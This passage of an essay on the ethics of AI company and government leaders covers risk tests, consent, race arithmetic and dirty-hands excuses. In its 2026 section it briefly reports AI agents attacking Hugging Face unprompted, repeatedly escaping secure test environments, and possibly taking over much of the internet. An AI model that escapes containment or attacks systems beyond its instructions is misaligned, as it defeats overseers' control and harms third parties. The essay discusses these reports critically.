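|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world has an equal share of both | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5 million people in one country bear the risk, and the 1,000 lives saved are spread unpredictably among 50 million patients elsewhere | Pass | Fail | Fail |
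| The same 5 million bear the risk, and the 1,000 are known patients elsewhere who will otherwise die | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the first case, each person is twice as likely to be saved by the system as killed by it. In the second case, each of the 5 million faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death (close to an average American's yearly risk of dying on the roads), while each patient gains only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being saved, so the exposed people have the stronger complaint. In the third case, a known patient faces certain death without the system, and so has a much stronger complaint than someone facing a 1 in 10,000 risk. Hansson's rule still blocks the release unless the 5 million get a fair share of benefits from elsewhere in the system.

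The third case also shows a fault in Scanlon's test. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths would rise to 5,000, but each patient's complaint would still outweigh each exposed person's. The test would therefore allow a release expected to kill five times as many people as it saves. The encyclopedia gives a smaller example. A hundred people are working in a field with a hidden mine that is certain to injure one of them. Only one other person can disarm it, and doing so will give that person pneumonia. The injury is ten times worse than pneumonia, but each worker has only a 1 per cent chance of it, so under the test the person who could disarm the mine has the strongest complaint and may refuse.

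The legal scholar Barbara Fried (2015) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles add up people's gains and losses under another name, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks. The first row of the table supports part of this criticism, because Scanlon's test and the total test give the same answer when everyone shares the risks and benefits equally. They give different answers when some people bear the danger and others benefit, which is common with AI.

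A leader should apply the total test first, with a wide margin for error, because a release that is expected to kill more people than it saves is very hard to defend. Hansson's rule should come next, because it requires the leader to find out who is exposed and what they get in return. Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and a company could abuse its vagueness by claiming that everybody benefits from AI in the end. The company should therefore have to name the benefit and show that it reaches the people in danger. An executive who never asks who those people are fails to meet the minimum standard. A good executive changes how the risks and benefits are distributed, for instance by giving the exposed country's hospitals free protection before the release.

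### What can stand in for consent

Asking the 5 million for their consent would be the most direct way to respect them, but Hansson explains that requiring everyone's actual consent can't work in a large society, because each person could veto everyone else's driving and heating, and nobody could do anything. Philosophers sometimes ask instead what people would agree to under ideal conditions, but people differ in how much risk they would accept, so there may be no single answer. Leaders therefore have to rely on imperfect substitutes for consent.

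**Compensation** works better before a disaster than after one. At $10 million for each death, 5 million deaths would cost $50 trillion, which no AI company could pay, and the dead could not collect it. Paying for the risk in advance would cost $1,000 for each exposed person ($10 million times a 1 in 10,000 risk of death), or $5 billion in total. A large company could afford that, and if the release isn't worth that much to the company, it has less reason to claim that the benefits justify the danger. But some people would refuse the risk at that price, and the payment doesn't make their refusal unreasonable.

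**Representation** gives some people the job of speaking for those who can't take part. A company could put patients' advocates on the committee that reviews releases, or appoint someone to argue for future generations. The usual weakness is that the company chooses the representatives. People who have power also have a reason not to share it. Goodin recalls in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that middle-class voters in nineteenth-century Britain who had won the vote tended to resist extending it, because more voters would dilute their own influence. Shareholders have the same reason to resist giving outsiders a say.

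Legal authorisation is usually the strongest substitute, because legislators answer to many of the people at risk and can attach conditions. They must understand the danger when they give permission, and a release isn't authorised just because no law forbids it. One country also can't give permission for another. The American government, for example, could not have consented to the breach of Australia's health system.

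**Public justification** means giving the people at risk the reasons for a decision in a form they can challenge. A leader owes them at least this, because it is possible even when the other substitutes are not. It requires publishing the estimated risk, the evidence for it and the alternatives early enough for objections to change the decision.

### Whether leaders should debate their critics

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, argues that anyone getting very rich by building machines they believe might kill everyone should publicly debate a serious critic at least once about why they are doing it and whether it will end well. The critic might be a Nobel prizewinner in the field or someone who saw the danger long before others did. Pace knew of no such debate when making this argument.

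Pace's demand applies to most of the leading company heads. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Musk has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Zuckerberg has not made a comparable statement, so the demand's wording may not cover him. But his duty to justify a risk to the people exposed to it doesn't depend on his own opinion of the risk.

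Another commenter replied to Pace that a chief executive needn't answer critics in person if capable staff do, as Google DeepMind's safety researchers have. The commenter added that executives already have the best possible incentive to be careful, because they and their families would die too. Pace answered that people under great pressure are good at convincing themselves, and that politicians often adopt policies that harm everyone, including themselves. Pace is more persuasive on this point, because an executive who underestimates the danger won't feel threatened by it.

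Another objection is that debate is a poor way to find the truth. It rewards speed, confidence and charm, which successful company heads tend to have, and an audience may remember a joke better than a flaw in a safety test. The side that wins may therefore be wrong. A debate also doesn't oblige anyone to change anything.

These are good reasons not to let a debate settle whether a system is safe. But Pace's main concern is accountability, and technical staff can't explain why their employer thinks it is entitled to take the risk. A written exchange would provide that accountability better than a live debate. The critic would choose the questions, the chief executive would answer under their own name, and both could check facts and reply before a third party published the whole exchange. An executive who refused every format but kept saying that the technology might kill everyone would be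 failing to justify the risk to the people who bear it.

### What the public wants

Surveys show what one large group of affected people thinks, although most recent ones cover only Americans. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the research centre AP-NORC, conducted on 24–28 September 2026. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64 per cent said it was too fast, about a quarter about right and 8 per cent too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said it was too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the same poll, about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation,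 and slightly fewer of competing with China.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight per cent said too little, and 8 per cent said too much. Many people also see benefits. In an earlier round, 57 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16 per cent expected a negative one.

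Support for a ban depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters who had signed up to online panels, a less reliable sample than a random one. Respondents had to choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78 to 8 per cent for standards |
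| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66 to 21 per cent for standards |
| A ban on more powerful systems or no regulation | 63 to 17 per cent for the ban |

The ban would last until research proved such systems safe. A campaigner could truthfully say that 63 per cent of voters chose a ban, and an industry lobbyist that only 21 per cent did. In the same survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. That figure is less informative because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them.

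Other polls found similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Because that figure combines the two answers, it may overstate outright opposition.

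Most Americans seem to want AI companies to continue, but more slowly and under strict rules. That preference doesn't settle whether a chief executive should release a particular medical system, but no company head can claim that the public has accepted the present arrangements.

### Company missions and legal duties

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Under the Delaware Code, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its public purpose. This requirement gives the affected people very little, although it resembles stakeholder theory turned into law. PocketLaw's *Section 365 Duties of directors* quotes the next part of the law, under which directors owe those people no duty on account of their interests. The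 Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* adds that the board decides how to weigh the different interests.

A Delaware court applied these rules to the sale of a public benefit corporation in July 2026. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) reports that, unlike directors of an ordinary company, the directors did not have to seek the best price for shareholders. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the court relied on a provision that protects directors when they balance the competing interests. The law therefore allows a board to put the public first but does little to require it.

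OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of the company's 2025 restructuring (Delaware News, 2025). OpenAI's certificate of incorporation contains the rule, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, considers it the most important of 20 concessions the two states obtained.

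If OpenAI were deciding on the medical release, its directors could not lawfully count the revenue lost by waiting a month. They could still argue that waiting would harm the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Their duty to the mission also depends on how it is worded. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety.

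Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, but the law lets its directors weigh that against investors' returns. Google DeepMind also says it wants AI to benefit humanity, and Zuckerberg and Musk describe similarly broad aims for Meta and SpaceXAI, but the parent companies are ordinary corporations with no such legal purpose.

The law rarely forces these companies to take a risk with other people's lives. A director of Alphabet could defend a month of testing as a way to avoid lawsuits and keep customers' trust, and under the business judgment rule a court would probably accept that. An executive who says that a duty to shareholders left no choice is therefore usually wrong. A stated duty to humanity deserves some credit when it binds a board, as OpenAI's now does in part, but the people affected still need someone who can enforce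 it.

### Acting against majority opinion

A leader may be more cautious than the majority wants. Even if most people were eager for the medical system, the chief executive could hold it back for a month of tests. The delay would do some harm, and the company would owe patients an explanation, but a company doesn't need the public's permission to keep a dangerous product off the market.

A leader needs a much better justification for taking a risk that most of the people exposed to it oppose. The leader may think these people have misunderstood the evidence, and may be right, as governments sometimes have been about vaccines. The proper response is to publish the evidence and try to change their minds. Even people who accept the company's estimate can reasonably refuse a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, because how much danger to accept is partly a question of values, on which the company has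 no special expertise. A leader should go ahead against most people's wishes only with clear legal authority, or in an emergency when there is no time to ask and waiting would plainly do more harm to the same people.

Majority support does not always justify a decision. If 50 million patients voted to put 5 million foreigners at risk for their own benefit, they would win easily, but the leader should refuse unless the people in danger received a fair share of the benefits.

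## Doing harm for a good end, and the argument that a rival would do worse

A leader who puts people at risk without their consent may admit this wrongs them but claim there was no choice. The chief executive with the hospital warning might say that a more reckless competitor will release a similar system next week, so a month of testing would only give that competitor the lead. Politicians made this kind of excuse long before AI, and philosophers have spent decades considering when to accept it.

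### Doing wrong in order to do right

A leader has dirty hands when they do a real wrong to prevent something worse. The phrase comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, and the American political theorist Michael Walzer made the problem a standard topic in philosophy with *Political Action* (1973). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes Walzer's two examples. In one, a political leader orders the torture of a suspected terrorist to try to save hundreds of people. In the other, a decent candidate wins an election by improperly promising favours to a corrupt party boss who controls a block of votes.

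Walzer thought that a leader could be right to do harm for a good end and still be guilty of it. He wrote of the moral politician that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him", because a purely moral person would refuse to do the harm and a purely political one would deny having done anything wrong.

Walzer later set a much higher bar for overriding the deepest moral rules than for bribing a party boss. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allowed leaders to override those rules only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is close and catastrophic for a whole people. His example was the British bombing of German cities between 1940 and 1942, when a Nazi victory seemed near and Britain had few other ways to fight. He thought this emergency had ended long before the bombing peaked.

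The German sociologist Max Weber had described the same conflict in a 1919 lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*. He distinguished an ethic of conviction, which means doing what is right and leaving the results to God, from an ethic of responsibility, which means answering for the foreseeable results, including those that come from other people's faults. Weber thought politics needed the second ethic, because politicians use force and can't disown the consequences. But he admired politicians who reached a limit and refused to go further. Without such a limit, an ethic of responsibility can excuse almost anything, since a leader can always predict that refusing would lead to something worse.

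Walzer objected that Weber's politician suffers in private, where nobody can check whether he has suffered enough. Walzer preferred the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who kill for a cause they believe is just and then accept execution. Politicians who do wrong for good reasons seldom face any penalty, and Walzer saw no easy way to impose one.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams asked which politicians people should want in office, given that the job sometimes requires disagreeable acts. In a 1978 essay, *Politics and Moral Character*, he argued that only those who are reluctant to do such things when they are necessary have much chance of avoiding them when they are not. Suppose that over a career a lie looks useful 20 times but is necessary only twice. A leader with no reluctance tells all 20 lies, 18 of them needlessly. A leader who hates lying and looks for another way isn't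 perfect, but might tell only four, two of them needlessly.

Some philosophers deny that there is a problem here. In *There Is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (in Primoratz, ed., 2007), Kai Nielsen held that a leader who chooses the lesser evil does the right thing, all things considered. Such a leader may feel guilty without being guilty. On this view, Walzer is mistaken to treat an unpleasant duty as a wrong.

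Defenders of Walzer reply that the guilt is appropriate. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes several of them, including one who says that regret acknowledges what was lost by doing what had to be done. This is true, but feelings are a poor basis for judging leaders. A better reply is that the leader still has obligations afterwards. A trustee who takes money from one child's fund to save another child's life may have made the right choice, but still owes the first child an explanation and, if possible, repayment. Nielsen could accept those obligations and still decline to call the act wrong. In judging a leader, whether the leader meets those obligations matters more than what philosophers call the act.

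### Leaders who think they are exceptions

Terry Price, a philosopher who studies leadership, argued in *Understanding Ethical Failures in Leadership* (2006) that leaders often behave badly because of mistaken beliefs, and not, as most people assume, because they knowingly do wrong for personal gain. They accept that lying or endangering people is generally wrong, but think that their own case is an exception. Because followers and organisations tell leaders that their goals are unusually important, leaders easily conclude that ordinary rules don't apply to people pursuing those goals.

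Price's account is especially worrying for AI. A chief executive who believes that the company could cure most diseases, or save humanity from a worse company, has a more impressive reason for making an exception than almost anyone in history. The reason might even be a good one. But the executive would feel just as sure if it were not, and sincerity offers no protection, because a leader who makes this mistake is sincere. People other than the leader therefore have to be able to check the excuse. Taken together, these arguments suggest five tests for it:

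1. **Real necessity.** Serious harm would probably follow soon if the leader kept to the duty.
2. **No better option.** The leader looked for ways to prevent the harm without wronging anyone, and tried the promising ones.
3. **Reluctance.** The leader did no more wrong than the emergency required, and stopped when it ended.
4. **Disclosure.** The leader told the people wronged. If that would have defeated the purpose, the leader told somebody entitled to judge the decision and told everyone else later.
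5. **Acceptance of consequences.** The leader repaired what harm they could and submitted to a penalty if others decided that one was due.

The chief executive cannot justify releasing the system early if no competitor is close. If one is close, the executive still has to explain why warning the hospitals, or asking a regulator to hold back both releases, would not have worked. The executive's conduct also has to show reluctance, because anyone can look troubled in an interview. An executive who releases to a few customers, fixes the fault and publishes the test results has acted reluctantly, regardless of how they feel.

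### The arithmetic of racing

People who make the race argument justify a risky step on the grounds that a worse rival would otherwise get there first. Saunders sets out the argument's structure with two invented competitors, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to do something that would harm other people. She believes it is justified because it improves her chance of beating Bob, her victory would be better for the world than his, and this benefit outweighs the harm.

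Alice could be right. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 per cent if her company builds the most powerful AI first and 10 per cent if Bob's does, and she has a 40 per cent chance of winning. The total risk is

(0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 10) = 8 per cent.

If she races, perhaps by cutting the time for safety tests, her chance of winning rises to 60 per cent and the total becomes

(0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 10) = 7 per cent.

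Racing has reduced the risk by one percentage point, but only if it doesn't make either company's system more dangerous. Shorter tests probably would, and Bob may cut his own tests to keep up. If racing adds more than one point to everyone's risk, Alice has made the world less safe. In general, racing helps only when

*g* × *D* > *e*,

where *g* is the increase in her chance of winning, *D* is how much more dangerous a victory for Bob would be, and *e* is the risk that racing adds whoever wins.

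The argument therefore depends heavily on *D*. If a reckless rival's victory would bring a 50 per cent risk, racing would be worthwhile even if it added almost nine percentage points to the risk. If Bob's risk is 6 per cent, racing is worthwhile only if it adds no more than 0.2 points. Alice is also likely to overestimate *D*, because she sees her own company's precautions every day and reads about Bob's mistakes in the news.

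The calculation also leaves out other options. If both companies waited a year and this halved the risk from each, the total would be 4 per cent, well below what Alice could achieve by racing. Seven per cent is also an appalling risk in itself.

Bob may be making the same calculation about Alice. Suppose each believes the risk is 5 per cent if their own company wins and 10 per cent if the other does. A company that races alone raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but if both race, their odds stay the same. Each company that races also adds 0.6 percentage points to the risk for everyone.

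| | Total risk as Alice sees it | Total risk as Bob sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| Only Alice races | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Only Bob races | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| Both race | 9.2% | 8.2% |

Alice thinks that racing lowers the risk by 0.4 points whatever Bob does, and Bob thinks the same about his own racing. So both race, and both believe the world is 1.2 points more dangerous than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which usually describes selfish people, but Alice and Bob care only about preventing a disaster.

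An enforceable agreement would solve their problem, and so would better information about each other. If each learned that the other's victory would add only 2 points of risk instead of 5, racing would remove 0.4 points of risk and add 0.6, so neither would want to race. Companies that let outsiders inspect their safety work and publish the results may therefore slow the race even without an agreement.

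### Rules for a race

Saunders proposes four principles for people who believe they have to race.

The first is to have an exit strategy. A leader should write down what would make them stop, such as a comfortable lead or a rival that has become less dangerous, and have a realistic plan for stopping. In Saunders's view, an AI company could stop trying to make its models more intelligent and keep staff working on products and on making existing models more reliable.

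Those in a race should also keep accurate intelligence on their rivals. Saunders warns against racing "your own shadow", or hurrying because a competitor might be close without checking whether one is. A competitor who keeps up by copying may be unable to overtake the leader. Anyone who cites China as a reason to hurry should rely on people who track the construction of Chinese data centres rather than on a rough guess.

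A third principle is to weigh the difference between the possible winners against the danger of racing. Saunders thinks some Western companies would be more responsible than others, but that the size of the difference is uncertain and could change. He fears an authoritarian state with dangerous AI, but fears even more that both sides will speed up and cut corners.

Finally, racers should seriously try the alternatives. Negotiation takes few resources compared with racing, and it can't succeed if nobody tries it. A country can attract a rival's scientists by making immigration easier, and companies can compete on safety and reliability. Saunders also considers sabotage, such as the wartime attacks on Norwegian heavy water that Germany could have used for nuclear research. He wouldn't condone sabotage today, and he would never condone it by anyone except a government.

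The American project to build an atomic bomb shows why it matters that people can stop when their reason for starting no longer holds. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned, but almost everyone else carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States used two bombs on Japan, which had never been the rival in the race. The scientists who stayed had replaced their original justification with other reasons, some of them respectable, including curiosity, loyalty to colleagues and the hope of ending the war sooner.

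In its 2018 charter, OpenAI published something like an exit condition, a promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. Saunders considers this promise mostly unrealistic. A company can always decide that its rival's values are not compatible enough. He gives OpenAI partial credit for one unsuccessful attempt to find an alternative to racing, but otherwise saw no serious effort there to follow these four principles.

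### What staff and company heads said in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. The names on the statement's website include Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025.

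In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests Anthropic's safety methods, stayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people.

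Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, compares leaving and staying to what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. People can speak freely if they leave but keep some influence if they stay. The usual reason for staying is that a less careful person would take the job. This is a small version of the race argument and has the same weakness, because a thousand employees can each believe it while together they speed the company up. Saunders suggests watching for warning signs, such as bosses who withhold important information or never seriously consider alternatives. He thinks the safest course is usually to leave if an employee can no longer uphold their own principles. Hubinger's public dissent is a point in Anthropic's favour, since he could dissent and keep his job. It also means that Anthropic's leaders cannot claim they didn't know about the danger.

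Dario Amodei published his own warning, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments negotiate with authoritarian states. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

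Three other company heads responded the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said that the direction was right but people still had to work out the details. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down, and that the company had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Two weeks later, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

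Musk and Hassabis gave up nothing by agreeing, so their statements are weak evidence of what either would sacrifice. OpenAI did give something up when it delayed and paused, but its agents keep escaping, so it has strong reasons of its own to stop. By September, the heads of four of the companies had said publicly that the race was too fast, or at least that slowing it was the right direction, so none of them can now justify racing by claiming that every rival insists on full speed.

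### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to projects that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using that model to research better ones.

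*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial. He estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. If his estimate is right, fear of China does not justify ruling out a six-week delay, and might not justify ruling out one twice as long.

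Postponing the training run for six weeks will probably do little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if it applied throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four.

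Longer waits help, but less than their length suggests. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

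*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström's view, Amodei has offered to slow to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Lifland also favours a pause, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

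These forecasts come from a model whose inputs are largely guesswork, and waiting has benefits besides delay. Using the six weeks to improve security could stop a thief from copying the next model, which a forecast of capabilities would not show. The estimate also affects how much credit Anthropic deserves for its sacrifice. If postponing one training run barely slows its research, it may barely weaken its competitive position either. Moving more than 100 people is probably the larger sacrifice.

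In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the simplest race argument, saying that Anthropic is not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says it wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he also writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, and that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable. This is a race argument about countries, and it supports the same decision to keep building.

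Anthropic only partly meets Saunders's principles. It publishes an estimate of how close its rivals are and has proposed alternatives to racing, but its exit conditions are vague. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say there what evidence would persuade him. The company's February 2026 policy has more specific conditions for a delay, but Anthropic's own leaders would judge whether it had met them.

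Amodei's own warning about the Hugging Face attack weakens his comparison of the possible winners. He told companies not to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, because similar though less severe incidents had happened at others, including Anthropic. He was right to warn them, but the more alike the companies are, the smaller *D* becomes and the less any of them can justify by the need to beat the others.

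### Whether the law forbids slowing down together

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that this might prevent a coordinated pause. Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions had sued. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse those companies of conspiring to slow development, which would reduce the value of what subscribers buy. The plaintiffs treat the public replies of 12 September as a large part of the evidence. They do not accuse Meta. These are allegations, and several people saying that a rival is right does not obviously amount to an agreement.

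Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition.

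Hawley's worry is reasonable, because companies that agree to slow down could also agree to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer, and customers would struggle to tell the difference. But the objection rules out less than company heads sometimes imply. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption, so a chief executive can still take the extra month, admit inspectors, publish exit conditions or ask legislators to bind everyone. The law does obstruct the agreement that would help Alice and Bob most, so a government has good reason to make the rule for them.

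### Trapped, or builders of the trap

On one reading, the company heads are trapped. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow only itself. If one stops, it may lose its place without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure because they have paid for data centres on the assumption of rapid progress. People of good faith could all move faster than any of them thinks wise, as Alice and Bob do.

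On the other reading, they helped to build the trap, because fear of a worse rival produced several new rivals. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed Google to rush out a competitor. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, another competitor, in 2021. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and also set up xAI. Zuckerberg offered researchers at rival companies enormous sums to join Meta in 2025. Hassabis has the best claim to have started before there was a race, but he sold DeepMind to Google, whose money and computers had alarmed the others.

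Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in managing this tension. He also says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead. In 2022, for example, it held back its first Claude model, partly for fear of starting a race, and OpenAI then released ChatGPT. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. Amodei concedes that a company can also encourage a race to the top without being in the lead, though less effectively, which makes staying in the lead harder to justify.

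In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Amodei could answer that the money also pays for safety research, but the listing gives him many more shareholders who expect the company to keep growing.

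Both readings can be true of the same person. A driver who speeds into a narrow tunnel may really be unable to turn round, even though the speeding caused the problem. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal statutes, limits the defence of necessity for anyone who recklessly or negligently created the emergency. Company heads who helped to start the race should likewise have a weaker excuse. If stopping alone would now make things worse, they shouldn't stop just to avoid taking part in the harm. But they have a greater duty than other people to help end the race, and they should accept larger losses in doing so.

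An executive who feels trapped by competition should welcome a law that slows every company equally, even if their own company would lose its lead. Their response to such a law is the clearest sign of whether they want to escape. Karpf doubts that Amodei would welcome one, because in Karpf's view Anthropic's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. The company's political spending does at least support candidates who want stronger safeguards. OpenAI's president and Meta have financed or set up funds on the opposing side, and an executive whose company works to defeat such limits cannot also give the excuse that nobody will impose them.

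## How the standard applies to heads of government

Company heads who say competition traps them need a rule that binds every company, and only governments can make one. Heads of government also make high-stakes decisions about welfare, policing and war. The same criteria apply to heads of government, but some are stricter for them and others are looser.

### What changes when the leader governs

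Governments can force people to obey. Someone who distrusts an AI company can refuse to buy its products, but nobody can opt out of the tax office or the criminal courts. The minimum standard for the quality of a decision is therefore stricter for a government. It needs better evidence to take someone's money or freedom than a company needs to send a bill, and it must let that person make their case to someone independent.

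An elected leader also has a mandate, which loosens the rule about acting against the wishes of the people affected. A company should rarely impose a serious risk on people who object, but a legislature may do so after an open debate, because its members answer to many of those people. The mandate covers only what voters and legislators could have known about. A prime minister who promises to reduce welfare fraud has a mandate to look for fraud, but not to demand money from people who owe nothing.

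Ambition for office is easier to excuse in a politician than in an executive, because elections depend on politicians wanting votes. But a politician has less excuse for private profit. An executive may own shares in the company they run, while a minister who owns shares in a company they regulate should sell them or let someone else decide.

Governments may keep more secrets than companies, for example about spies and negotiations. They still owe a full account to someone who has clearance to hear it and the power to act on it, such as a court or a parliamentary committee. Secrecy makes this duty more important, because voters cannot punish a mistake they never learn about.

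Heads of government bear more responsibility for inaction than company leaders do. A company that doesn't offer hospitals better protection against cyberattacks usually wrongs nobody. A government that knows hospitals are exposed and does nothing has failed at its job, because nobody else can require them to improve. But governments can also act too soon. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may be badly designed and hard to remove, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Xavier suggests deciding in advance which discoveries or incidents would trigger stricter controls, which gives a leader who waits a plan for when to act.

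Heads of government owe their own citizens more than they owe foreigners. They may favor citizens when sharing out benefits, for example by building hospitals at home before paying for any abroad, but this doesn't entitle them to put foreigners in serious danger for a modest gain at home.

Political leaders will have the excuse of dirty hands more often than executives, because they face more real emergencies. But courts and legislatures should examine the excuse more closely when a political leader uses it, because a government can often declare the emergency itself.

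### Whether elections hold leaders to account

Elections can select good leaders and deter bad conduct only if voters respond to what leaders do. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested this in the United States by comparing each county's vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

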